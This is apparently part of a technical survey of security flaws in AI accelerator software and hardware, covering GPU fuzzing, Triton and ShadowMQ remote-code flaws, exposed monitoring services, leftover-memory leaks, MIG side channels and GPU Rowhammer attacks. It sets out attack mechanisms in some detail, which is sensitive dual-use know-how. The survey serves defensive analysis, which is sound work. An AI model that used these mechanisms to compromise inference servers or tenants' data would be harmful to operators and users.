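Fuzzing works well on CPU programs because most serious errors cause a crash that the fuzzer can detect. GPUs report errors poorly, so *CuFuzz* translates CUDA programs into CPU programs. Each block of GPU threads becomes one CPU thread, which runs the original threads' work in a loop. The translated program keeps the same memory errors, so existing fuzzers and debugging tools can find them.

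A CPU is slow at work meant for thousands of threads, so CuFuzz runs as few threads as it can. In many GPU programs, each thread calculates its position in memory as *M* × *i* + *N* × *j* + *C*, where *i* is the thread's number within its block, *j* is the block's number, and *M*, *N* and *C* are the same for all threads. The smallest and largest results come from the first or last thread of the first or last block. If any thread goes out of bounds, at least one of these four threads does too, so CuFuzz can skip the rest.

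This argument fails if the program tells some threads to do nothing, as many programs do. CuFuzz then runs whole blocks, starting with the first and last and working inwards, until it has run every instruction that uses memory. This shortcut is sensible but could miss an error that occurs only in a middle block. CuFuzz also deletes calculations that don't affect which memory a program uses. The program then no longer produces the right answers, but CuFuzz doesn't need them to find memory errors.

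Running fewer threads made testing 32 times faster on average than with a plain translation, and deleting calculations added another 33%. The paper doesn't compare these speeds with running the original programs on a GPU. In the tests, CuFuzz's speed ranged from one run every three seconds to about 80 runs a second. Testing large AI programs could therefore be slow, but developers do this testing before release, so the slowness doesn't affect users.

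The developers tested 14 programs for 12 hours each and reported 122 "security vulnerabilities", a term that overstates what they found. In 67 cases the program stopped responding, and 40 were crashes in the part that runs on the CPU. Only 15 were crashes in GPU code. Some of the CPU crashes were errors that a program didn't handle when it received bad settings. One repeated crash came from a bug in CuFuzz itself.

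The programs were also small benchmarks written to measure speed, so their developers had little reason to protect them from hostile input. Finding bugs in them shows that the method works, but is weak evidence of how common such bugs are in the software that runs large AI models. CuFuzz also needs a program's source code, so outsiders can't use it on NVIDIA's closed libraries, including cuBLAS.

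### WarpGuard

WarpGuard works on compiled GPU programs, so it doesn't need their source code. It tries to stop attackers from using memory errors to redirect a program, but doesn't fix the errors themselves. When a function starts, WarpGuard records its return address and a code that an attacker can't forge without a secret key. Before the function returns, it compares the actual address with the record and stops the GPU program if they differ. For indirect jumps, it builds a list of allowed destinations from the compiled file and blocks all others.

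Santos-Grueiro analysed 77 compiled files with WarpGuard and ran attacks that corrupted return addresses and function tables. WarpGuard stopped the attacks wherever it had placed a check, but it can't place one everywhere because some files don't contain enough information to show where a jump may go. Some jumps have several allowed destinations, and an attacker can still switch between them.

WarpGuard's protection is far too slow for normal use. In the version that covers the most programs, jobs took about nine to ten times as long, an overhead of 800% to 928%. Almost all of this overhead comes from NVBit, the tool WarpGuard uses to insert its checks while a program runs, rather than from the checks themselves.

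A second version adds the checks to the compiled program beforehand to avoid NVBit's delays. It did so in two short tests, but there are no figures for its speed on large programs. It works only on reviewed code for one generation of NVIDIA GPU. When Santos-Grueiro tried it on 59 compiled programs, it could protect at least part of 17. Extending it would take a lot of work, because a new GPU or compiler can change the instructions that WarpGuard has to recognise.

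WarpGuard trusts the driver and the host, so it does not protect against the kernel flaws described earlier. Current GPUs also have no protected place to keep WarpGuard's secret key from other code on the chip, so an attacker who could read the key might be able to forge the records. Because WarpGuard stops a program at each failed check, an attacker can easily interrupt a service, though stopping is usually better than letting the attack continue.

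For now, CuFuzz's approach seems more useful than WarpGuard's to companies that write GPU software. They can test their code without slowing down their customers' work, and each bug they fix protects every user who installs the new version. WarpGuard would be more useful for closed libraries that customers can't test or fix, if its faster version covered them.

### Kits from other makers

None of these studies tested AMD's ROCm, Huawei's CANN (the kit for its Ascend AI chips) or the kits for other makers' NPUs. CuFuzz and WarpGuard work only with CUDA programs. The results therefore can't show whether NVIDIA's software is safer than its rivals'.

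Software for other chips probably contains some of the same mistakes. AMD's programming language for GPUs is also based on C++, so a CUDA program that writes past the end of an array will usually still do so after a developer converts it for an AMD chip. Whether an attacker could then take over the program depends on how AMD's compiler and hardware handle return addresses. Kits for other accelerators may also generate code that passes calls between the CPU and the chip, and that code could contain the same kind of mistake as the code generated by Hexagon's kit.

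A lack of published flaws isn't strong evidence that a kit is safe. SiliconANGLE noted in 2020 that experts rarely reported flaws in DSPs, partly because makers kept the designs and code secret. Check Point had to repair an emulator before it could test Hexagon libraries, and researchers testing a less common chip may have to build one.

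## Vendor software for serving models and monitoring chips

Most of the flaws described so far require an attacker to run a program on the target machine, start a container there or get someone to open a file. Chip makers' serving and monitoring software is easier to reach, because anyone who can connect to it over a network can attack it.

The serving program, called an inference server, picks the model for each request and groups requests that arrive at nearly the same time so that the GPU can process them together. A monitoring agent publishes each GPU's temperature, memory and power use, and errors for a central program to collect.

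Operators usually intend both model-serving and GPU-monitoring software for internal use. Customers use a website or app that passes their requests to the inference server, and only the operator's staff need the GPU readings. This may be why so much of this software requires no password by default.

### The flaws in Triton

NVIDIA's open-source Triton Inference Server, now called Dynamo-Triton, runs models from all the major frameworks, with a separate component, called a backend, for each one. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published in August 2025, describes three flaws that together could let a stranger take over the server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334).

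The attack goes through the Python backend, which several other backends also rely on. The Python backend uses two processes, one that handles requests and one that runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write, because this is faster than sending copies. The region has a long, random name, and its privacy depended on outsiders not knowing that name.

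When a request was too large for the memory region, Triton returned an error message that included the region's full name. The leak looks minor because the name alone gives no access to the memory.

But Triton also has a public feature that lets a client exchange data with the server through shared memory. The client gives Triton the name of a memory region and tells it to read inputs from that region or write results to it. Triton didn't check whether the region belonged to the client or to Triton. An attacker could therefore submit the leaked name and use ordinary requests to read and change the backend's private data. That data includes pointers and the messages between the two processes, and Wiz says an attacker could corrupt them to make the server run code.

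Wiz did not publish the details of this last step, but an advisory from the same month makes it more believable. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a different flaw in how Triton handles its internal messages. Combined with other flaws, this flaw let an attacker run code as root without logging in.

Someone who controls the server can copy its models, which may have cost a lot to train, and read the data that users send. They can also change the models' answers, which could be hard to notice because the service would keep working. For example, a bank's fraud detector might approve payments to certain accounts and treat all others normally.

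Triton often runs in a container, so an attacker who controls it doesn't necessarily control the host. But a container with access to a GPU can send ioctls to the host's driver, so the attacker could then try a driver flaw like the ones Quarkslab and IBM's researchers found. Exploiting such a flaw normally requires an account on the machine, but an attacker who has first taken over Triton could do it over the network.

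NVIDIA fixed the three flaws in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported them. SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* reports that the same bulletin covered more than a dozen flaws. In September, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of more flaws in Triton, including one in the Python backend with a score of 9.8, and advised moving to version 25.08.

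A similar leak has since appeared in Dynamo, a newer NVIDIA product that serves a model across many machines. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47622* (2026), an attacker could make Dynamo produce error messages containing sensitive information. The severity score of 5.3 is reasonable for a leak on its own, but the attack on Triton also began with a leak.

### ShadowMQ

A large language model often needs several GPUs, so the software that serves it runs as several processes, sometimes on different machines. Many projects connect these processes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and turns it back into a Python object using pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects.

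Pickle is unsafe for untrusted data because a pickled object can include instructions that Python runs while loading it. In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications on Meta's models, loaded pickled messages from network connections without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach such a connection could run code on the server.

Oligo then found nearly the same code in other inference projects, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, which runs language models on NVIDIA GPUs. It published the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. The projects responded differently:

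| Project | Developer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Added a check on who sent each message in May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, in June 2025 |
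| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft (research project) | No fix when Oligo published |

Oligo blames copying between projects. The evidence is strong for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with a note that its developers adapted it from vLLM. Oligo also says Max Server borrowed code from both. Oligo doesn't say where NVIDIA's code came from, and two teams could easily have chosen the same convenient function independently. Either way, fixing the flaw in one project left it in the others, so someone had to find and report it in each.

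Replacing pickle is the safer fix, because JSON and msgpack messages normally contain only data. NVIDIA instead kept pickle and required each message to carry an authentication code that only someone with a secret key can calculate. This blocks senders who lack the key, but an attacker who steals it may still be able to run code. The check also didn't cover every part of TensorRT-LLM. Eventus Security describes a later flaw, CVE-2025-33255, in which another part loaded unsafe data, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.2.1.

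It isn't clear how many servers were at risk. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, often without pickle, so the number of vulnerable AI servers is probably much smaller. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. The scores may differ because of different assumptions about how easily an attacker can reach the connection.

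### Services left open

Attackers don't always need a flaw in the code. Riva is NVIDIA's software for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. Trend Micro's *NVIDIA Riva Vulnerabilities Leave AI-Powered Speech and Translation Services at Risk* reports that when administrators followed NVIDIA's quick-start guide, the service accepted connections from any network that could reach the machine and required no password.

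Riva's setup script let administrators add certificates, which encrypted the traffic and proved to clients that the server was genuine. The server never checked the clients, however, so strangers could still use it over an encrypted connection, and administrators could easily have thought they had secured it. Riva also passes its work to a Triton server, and following the guide left that server's network ports open. A stranger could therefore bypass Riva and send requests straight to Triton.

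Trend Micro found only 54 internet addresses with an exposed Riva service. The most likely harm is that strangers use expensive GPUs for free, but some of those machines may also have been open to attacks on Triton. NVIDIA fixed the two flaws behind the exposure, CVE-2025-23242 and CVE-2025-23243.

Attackers target this kind of software. *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (Jack, 2026) reported in November 2026 that CISA had added a flaw in GPUStack to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. GPUStack, which manages groups of GPUs and serves models on them, doesn't come from a chip maker. The flaw gave anyone administrator rights if requests reached GPUStack through a proxy (a program that forwards traffic) on the same machine.

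### DCGM Exporter

NVIDIA's main monitoring tool for data centres is the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). A companion program, DCGM Exporter, publishes DCGM's readings as a web page that monitoring systems such as Prometheus fetch every few seconds or minutes. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reports what the security company Lava found when it searched the internet for these pages.

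In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing readings from over 12,000 GPUs, which it valued at about $100 million. They belonged to nearly 300 organisations, and 44% of the GPUs were in the United States. None of the servers required a password or encrypted the connection. Some were at GPU cloud providers, which weren't necessarily at fault. Voltage Park, which had the largest group, said its customers had set up all of its exposed DCGM Exporters.

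The readings show which GPUs a server has, how busy they are and whether they are failing. An attacker could use them to choose a target, or a competitor could learn how much computing power a company is using. Prometheus's developers don't regard such readings as secret, according to Trend Micro's *Observability Exposed*. That assumption is sensible inside a private network, but it gives administrators little reason to add a password.

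About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages, which developers use to see how a program uses time and memory. Some of these pages keep a request open for as long as the visitor asks, so enough simultaneous requests could use up the exporter's memory and crash it. Lava first assumed that administrators had turned the pages on by mistake, but then got the same result with NVIDIA's official container and its standard settings. NVIDIA gave the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, a severity score of 8.2.

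An exporter crash doesn't stop the GPUs, so users may notice nothing, but the operator loses warnings of overheating and hardware errors. One slow machine can hold up a whole training job, which can cut the work done by more than 10%, according to Thoughtworks' *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter* (2025). Criminals who break into GPU servers often mine cryptocurrency, and an unexplained rise in GPU use may be the first sign of it. An attacker could crash the exporter beforehand to hide that rise.

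This trick is less useful against a well-designed monitoring system, which treats missing readings as a warning. CERT.UG's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter*, an advisory from Uganda's national cybersecurity team, warns that a long attack could also destabilise the machine and other services on it, but rates the flaw as medium. For most operators, medium seems more accurate than 8.2, because the flaw doesn't give an attacker control of the server or access to its models.

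NVIDIA released the fix in stages. According to its *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* (2026), a version released on 7 May turned the debugging pages off by default, and another on 15 July strengthened the protection around them. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists the May version as still vulnerable, so operators need the July version or a later one. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 28 July, and news outlets covered Lava's survey in October. On the day of the bulletin, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no known attacks but said that an attack could be automated.

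### Closing the services off

The most effective protection is to keep these services on a private network. A firewall that admits only the operator's own systems would have stopped outsiders from exploiting any of the flaws above, even before the flaws were discovered. It does little against an attacker who is already inside the network, so the services also need to check who is connecting.

Making such checks optional doesn't work well. DCGM Exporter has supported passwords and encryption since January 2024, yet none of the servers Lava found more than two years later used either. NVIDIA now requires a password, encryption or both before the exporter's debugging pages can be turned on, according to a configuration file distributed by Chainguard, a supplier of container images. A password is the better choice, because encryption alone doesn't keep strangers out unless the server also checks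 the client's certificate, as the Riva case showed.

Operators can also turn off features they don't use. NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension* explains that a client has to create a shared-memory region before registering it with Triton, so the feature mainly helps clients on the same machine. Operators whose clients all connect over the network gain nothing from it. But Triton's ready-made version turns on all features, including this one, and leaves operators to restrict them.

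NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* also recommends running Triton as a user with limited rights. The ready-made container includes such a user, but the operator has to select it. An attacker who compromised Triton could still steal any model it can read, but would find it harder to gain further access.

Updating an inference server is usually easier than updating a driver, since it doesn't require emptying the whole machine.

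### How much depends on the accelerator

Hardly any of these flaws need an accelerator. Triton can run on a CPU alone, and Wiz's attack used ordinary system memory. Any Python program that loads pickled messages from untrusted senders has the ShadowMQ problem. The debugging pages in DCGM Exporter come from Go, a general-purpose programming language. HackSignal's *Critical Security Flaws Found in 336,000 Exposed Prometheus Monitoring Servers* describes how researchers at Aqua Nautilus crashed cloud servers through similar pages in ordinary monitoring software.

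Other NVIDIA data-centre products have had equally familiar problems. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that a tool for managing physical servers contained a hard-coded password or key, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8. In November 2026, NVIDIA disclosed that attackers could reach the management functions of AIStore, its storage software for training data, without logging in, according to Security NEXT's *AI向けストレージ基盤「NVIDIA AIStore」に複数の脆弱性* (2026).

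Accelerators do have an indirect influence. They are expensive, so developers work hard to keep them busy, and shared memory and fast messaging between processes help with that. But databases and trading systems also use these techniques, and neither technique requires a server to trust unknown clients.

The flaw in this section that comes closest to an accelerator flaw was in AMD's Device Metrics Exporter. The tool does much the same job as NVIDIA's exporter, but it also started a service that can change a GPU's settings. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that this service accepted commands without a login from any network that could reach the machine. An attacker could have changed the GPU's configuration and perhaps made it unusable. Opening a service to every network by default is a common mistake in other software, but here it gave outsiders control over the chip.

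AMD scored the flaw at 9.2 and has fixed it. The flaw affected only the version packaged for Debian Linux, not the ones for Docker and Kubernetes. AMD argues that the practical risk is much lower than the score suggests, because modern data centres normally have firewalls and restrict traffic. Most data centres probably do, but the owners of the 2,000 servers Lava found had left a very similar tool open to the internet.

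## Data left behind in accelerator memory

An operator can fix every flaw described so far and still expose one customer's data to another, because some chips don't clear a type of small, very fast memory between programs. A GPU groups its cores into compute units, and each unit typically has 16 to 64 kilobytes of this memory. The cores in a unit use it to store numbers they need repeatedly, since fetching them from the GPU's main memory takes much longer.

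OpenCL, a programming interface that works on many makers' GPUs, calls this "local memory". (NVIDIA calls it "shared memory". In CUDA, "local memory" means each thread's private memory.)

When one program finishes, the next gets the same local memory. If nothing has cleared it, the new program can read the previous program's data before overwriting it. Page tables don't prevent this, because the new program is allowed to use that memory.

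### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits published *LeftoverLocals*, which showed that data left in a chip's local memory could reveal another user's conversation with a language model (CVE-2023-4969). To test a chip, the researchers ran two programs at once. One repeatedly filled local memory with a known number, while the other repeatedly read local memory it had never written to. If the second program read the known number, the chip was leaking data. Data also leaked between Docker containers.

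In the main experiment, a "victim" chatted with a 7-billion-parameter model running in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program, on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT desktop graphics card. The card has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total, and the attacker could collect roughly that much in each run. The model has about 33 layers, so the total was about 181 MB per query.

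The stolen data covered only a small part of what the model computes, so the attacker first had to work out which model the victim was using. About 80 MB of the data was weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An attacker could identify the model by comparing these with the weights of published models. Trail of Bits assumed this comparison would be easy and didn't report testing it.

The attacker then looked for the model's last step. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by multiplying a large table of weights, *W*, by a short list of numbers, *h*, calculated from the conversation so far. *W* was about 128 MB, far too big to steal from local memory, but the attacker could download it with the published model. The list *h* was only about 4 KB and fitted entirely in local memory, so the attacker could steal it and multiply it by *W* to get the victim's next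 token.

Repeating this for every token reproduced most of the model's answer. Some tokens were missing or appeared twice because the GPU didn't always run the attacker's program at the right moment. Others were wrong but related, such as "Facebook" in an answer that mentioned Google and Amazon.

The researchers made the attack easier by replacing llama.cpp's code for the last multiplication with their own version, which kept *h* in local memory instead of partial results. Trail of Bits says more complex mathematics would give the same result with the original code, but it didn't demonstrate this. The attack also depends on published weights, so it wouldn't work in this form against a company's private model. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the chip leaked data, but weaker evidence that an attacker could have read the chats of ordinary llama.cpp users.

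An attacker also has to run a program on the victim's GPU while the victim is using it. Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, but thought large cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs this way. On phones, Trail of Bits usually couldn't run a GPU program in the background while another app was in use.

### No promise to clear memory

In LeftoverLocals, the attacker's program used ordinary interfaces and read only memory the GPU had allocated to it. It didn't need special rights or a driver bug like those Quarkslab found. Reading memory before writing to it is "undefined behaviour", meaning the programming standard doesn't specify what the program will receive, so a chip could comply whether it returned zeros or someone else's data.

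Vulkan, another interface for many makers' GPUs, has a broader rule. If the operating system guarantees that one process can't see another's memory, Vulkan software must not break that guarantee. Trail of Bits says the affected chips clearly broke this rule, which seems right. But the rule doesn't specify who should clear local memory or when, and Trail of Bits knew of no standard test that would have caught the leak. WebGPU, the interface for web pages, clears local memory before a program uses it, and Trail of Bits found only zeros when reading that memory through WebGPU, even on vulnerable chips.

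With no specific requirement, each maker had decided for itself. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers:

| Maker | Result | Response by January 2024, unless dated |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leaked | Optional clearing mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Leaked | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips |
| Qualcomm | Leaked | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak seen, but Google found one on other devices | Fix in its December 2023 driver kit |
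| NVIDIA | No leak seen | Said its devices weren't affected |
| Arm | Unexplained data, but not the known number | Said the data didn't come from a leak |
| Intel | No leak seen | No reply |

NVIDIA may have done well because earlier academic research had already found that its GPUs leaked data between processes through several kinds of memory, including this one. A clean result for some of a maker's chips doesn't rule out leaks in its others, as the Imagination case shows.

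Apple's response left the most uncertainty. In its statement to CERT/CC, the US centre that coordinated the disclosure, Apple mentioned fixes only in the M3 and A17. Trail of Bits found that an older iPad also seemed to be fixed, but an M2 MacBook Air was still leaking data six days before publication.

### The cost of clearing

A GPU can overwrite a few megabytes very quickly, but it is harder to ensure that this happens before anyone else's program runs. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs by running a separate program after each calculation. An attacker's program could get into the queue between the calculation and the clearing program and read the data first.

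AMD's fix is a new operating mode. In this mode, the driver makes all processes take turns on the GPU, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*. Between jobs, the driver runs a "cleaner shader", a small GPU program that wipes local memory and the registers, where cores hold the numbers they are working on.

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* attributes most of the slowdown to processes taking turns and the rest to clearing memory, but it gives no figures. The slowdown grows with the number of processes that would otherwise have run at the same time. It may be barely noticeable on a computer with one user, but it will be greatest on busy shared servers, where the protection is most needed.

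AMD leaves the mode off unless an administrator turns it on. This is reasonable for a gaming PC but risky for a shared server, because an operator could install the new driver and assume that the leak was gone. The drivers were also slow to arrive. AMD released an update for virtual-machine hosts using its MI300X data-centre chip in May 2024, but the MI210 did not get one until June 2025. When AMD last revised its bulletin, in July 2025, it still aimed to release Windows drivers for some older Radeon cards in October, 21 months after the flaw became public.

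Users could in theory protect themselves by making every GPU program erase its local memory before it ends. Few can, since much of the code for these programs is in libraries they can't easily change. A compiler may also delete the erasing step because it has no effect on the program's results.

AMD has also disclosed leaks from other kinds of memory. *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes CVE-2024-21969, which let a program read old image data from registers. The same optional mode protects against it. In February 2025, AMD disclosed in *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* that its Linux drivers didn't always clear the GPU's main memory (CVE-2024-36353). Main memory is thousands of times larger than local memory and can hold a whole model, so this leak could have exposed more data. Linux has included a fix since kernel version 6.10, and AMD says its Instinct data-centre chips weren't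 affected.

### Timing leaks on a partitioned GPU

Clearing memory doesn't prevent side-channel attacks, because the attacker doesn't read the victim's data directly but measures an effect of the victim's work, such as a delay in the attacker's own program. Two cooperating programs can use the same effect as a covert channel to pass messages secretly. Researchers use covert channels to measure how much information a leak can carry.

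NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own cores, cache and memory. This should prevent most interference between tenants. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) documents a leak through the cache despite this separation.

The leak comes from memory barriers, instructions that make a program finish its earlier reads and writes before it starts new ones. On NVIDIA's H100, a barrier in one instance slightly delays some memory reads in the others. The researchers think each barrier triggers an operation in every instance's part of the cache. The driver also issues barriers whenever a program starts a new calculation on the GPU, so an attacker in another instance can detect when calculations start.

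The delay averages about 0.7%. The timing of ordinary reads varies too much for an attacker to notice it reliably, but the researchers found a less common type of read with much steadier timing. The attacker needs no administrator rights and shares no data with the victim.

Language models are good targets because they start so many calculations. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, involved about 19,000. The calculations take different amounts of time, which gives each model a recognisable timing pattern. The researchers recorded 300 three-second traces from each of 20 models, using varied prompts, and trained a neural network to tell the models apart. On traces it hadn't seen, the network reached an F1 score of 94%, a measure that counts both false matches and misses. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

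The attacker could also measure the length of an answer. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so longer answers take longer. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack found the exact length 97.4% of the time. The lengths of the prompt and answer together may reveal the type of task, since a long prompt with a short answer is often a request for a summary.

This is much less than LeftoverLocals revealed, and the conditions favoured the attacker. The victim handled one request at a time. A busy service processes several together, and the attacker then can't tell which length belongs to which request. Gu, Levine and colleagues argue that customers with only part of a GPU are likely to have light workloads, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Other tenants also add noise. The covert channel carried up to 1.57 kilobits a second with nobody else on the GPU, and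 between 0.77 and 0.93 with two other active workloads.

Changing the driver version made no difference in tests of releases from August 2024 to July 2025. On the older A100 and A30, starting a calculation doesn't cause these barriers, so the attack on language models fails, though the covert channel still works.

The defences that the researchers suggest are burdensome. A customer could rent a second instance and run random barriers in it to hide the real ones, or rewrite a program to use fewer, longer calculations. The rewrite would be difficult for anyone who relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries. AMD's MI300X can be divided in a similar way, but the researchers had no access to one and couldn't test it.

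### Leaks through the shared driver

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a more recent attack on MIG that works partly through the driver. The paper studies NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and hardware counters record how often it reads each region. When a count is high enough, the driver moves that region's data to the GPU's own memory to make later reads faster.

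All MIG instances share these counters. Tenants in containers also share the driver, so one tenant's requests can delay another's. An attacker can repeatedly make the driver move the attacker's own data and measure the delay, which shows how busy the victim keeps the driver.

Using these delays, the researchers identified with about 94% accuracy which of 20 language models the victim was running. When they trained their classifier on a machine at one provider and used it at another, accuracy fell to 72%, which is probably closer to what a real attacker could expect. They also estimated the combined length of prompt and answer to within 4.6 tokens on average, but they tested this with only 20 prompts and one small model.

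The attack could even identify programs that didn't use the GPU, with up to 89% accuracy among 25 CPU benchmarks. The paper attributes this to a lock on a process's record of its memory, but that explanation seems incomplete because the attacker and victim are separate processes, each with its own lock.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The leak is coarse, since the attack reveals the model and the length of the text but none of the words. The argument about NVLink is less convincing, because Nazaraliyev and colleagues say the attack doesn't require tenants to share it. NVIDIA also advertises MIG as strong, hardware-enforced isolation, so a customer could reasonably expect its neighbours not to learn which model it runs.

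NVIDIA might be able to reduce the driver delays with an update that handles each instance's requests separately. Dividing the counters would probably need new hardware. Giving each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver might help, but NVIDIA doesn't support this on the GH200, and virtual machines have had leaks too. At the 2026 NDSS security conference, Jin, Guo and Zhang presented attacks between virtual machines that share an NVIDIA GPU, using the small cache where the GPU keeps recent address translations.

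Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents most of these leaks, but the GPUs in a server are often linked. *NVBleed* (2025) found that activity on NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, was visible from other virtual machines on Google's cloud. An attacker could use it to identify which 3D character a victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%. To rule out such leaks, an operator therefore has to keep customers from sharing links as well as GPUs.

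## Bit flips in GPU memory caused by ordinary programs

An attacker who shares a GPU may be able to change another customer's data as well as spy on it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads its own memory so often that bits flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 in nearby memory it has no permission to use. Page tables don't stop this, because the program reads only its own memory.

Researchers first reported Rowhammer in 2014, in computers' main memory. In 2025, a team at the University of Toronto showed that it also works on the separate memory of an NVIDIA graphics card. Within about a year, GPU attacks had progressed from degrading a model's answers to taking over the host computer, even with NVIDIA's recommended protection switched on.

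### How hammering works

A GPU's main memory is a type of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and the rows are grouped into banks. To read anything in a row, the chip first opens the whole row by copying it into a buffer.

Opening a memory row slightly disturbs the charge in neighboring rows. One opening is harmless, but thousands between two refreshes can flip a bit. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) studied NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The card's weakest cells flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row, and the card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds.

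Memory makers defend against this with chips that detect rows a program opens unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. But a chip can track only a limited number of rows in each bank, so an attacker opens many decoy rows to hide the ones that cause the bit flips.

A GPU takes about 300 nanoseconds to fetch data from its main memory, around five times as long as a CPU, so a program with a single thread is too slow to flip bits. CUDA lets an attacker run many threads at once, and with them the Toronto team got close to the fastest rate the memory allows. NVIDIA's GPUs also let a program remove data from the cache, so that each new read goes to the DRAM.

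CUDA hides where data is physically stored, even from an administrator. An attacker needs to know which addresses share a bank and which rows are close together. The researchers worked this out from timing, since reading two rows in the same bank takes slightly longer than reading rows in different banks. Mapping one bank took four hours, but the results remained valid after a restart. Hiding the addresses therefore makes the attack slower to prepare but doesn't prevent it.

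### GPUHammer and model weights

GPUHammer, the first attack, produced only eight bit flips across four memory banks of an A6000, after about 30 hours of hammering per bank. It produced none on a laptop RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6, or on an A100 data-centre GPU.

Even one flip can ruin a model if it hits the right bit of a weight. Many models store weights as 16-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*. For most positive numbers, the value is

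2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

The number 0.5 has *e* = 14 and *f* = 0, which gives 2^(−1). In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the top bit makes it 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2^15, which is 32,768. The weight is now 65,536 times too large and can be far larger than everything the model adds it to. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005.

Lin and colleagues tested this on five models that recognise objects in photographs. The table gives the results for one of the damaging flips:

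| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The photographs come from 1,000 categories, so the damaged models did no better than guessing. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were usually enough. The damage depended heavily on which bit flipped. Two of the four flips tested hit the top bit of the exponent, while the other two hit the fraction and barely affected accuracy. None of the flips could hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

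The attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, with error correction off. The victim used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. The attacker could therefore free the vulnerable memory location just before the victim loaded its model, so that one of the model's weights was stored there.

This sabotage is fairly crude, because an operator would soon notice a model that gets almost everything wrong and could fix it by reloading the weights. GPUHammer mattered more as proof that an ordinary CUDA program could change another user's data.

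### GPUBreach and the page tables

A bit flip is much more dangerous in a page table than in a weight. Each entry in a GPU's page table gives the physical location of one block, or page, of a program's memory. It also contains a few settings, including whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's.

In GPUBreach, published in April 2026, Lin and colleagues flipped a bit in the memory address stored in one of the attacker's own page-table entries. The entry then pointed to a page 16 MB away. If that page holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program can edit that table as ordinary data and then point its own addresses anywhere in the GPU's memory, including at other users' data.

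The driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data, which should put them out of reach of hammering. But when the usual area is full, the driver puts new tables among the data. The researchers used unified virtual memory to fill that area and steer a new table next to memory they controlled.

The attack produced 34 bit flips in six memory banks of an A6000, nine of which were usable. Finding a usable flip took about three hours on average. The least reliable step after that was getting the corrupted page-table entry to point to a page the attacker controlled, which worked in 22 of 50 attempts. Because the program could retry after a failure, it took about 17 seconds on average to gain control of the GPU's memory once it had a usable flip.

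The researchers used this access to steal secret keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC, a library for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Each key was on the GPU for less than a millisecond, and they captured 44 keys in 1,000 tries. They also used the attack to steal a language model's weights from a running server.

In another test, changing a single instruction in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library cut the accuracy of the same five image models to about 0.1%. This attack is less stealthy than the paper claims. The failure would be obvious, but its cause would be hard to find because users can't see the code on the GPU and the model's weights would be intact.

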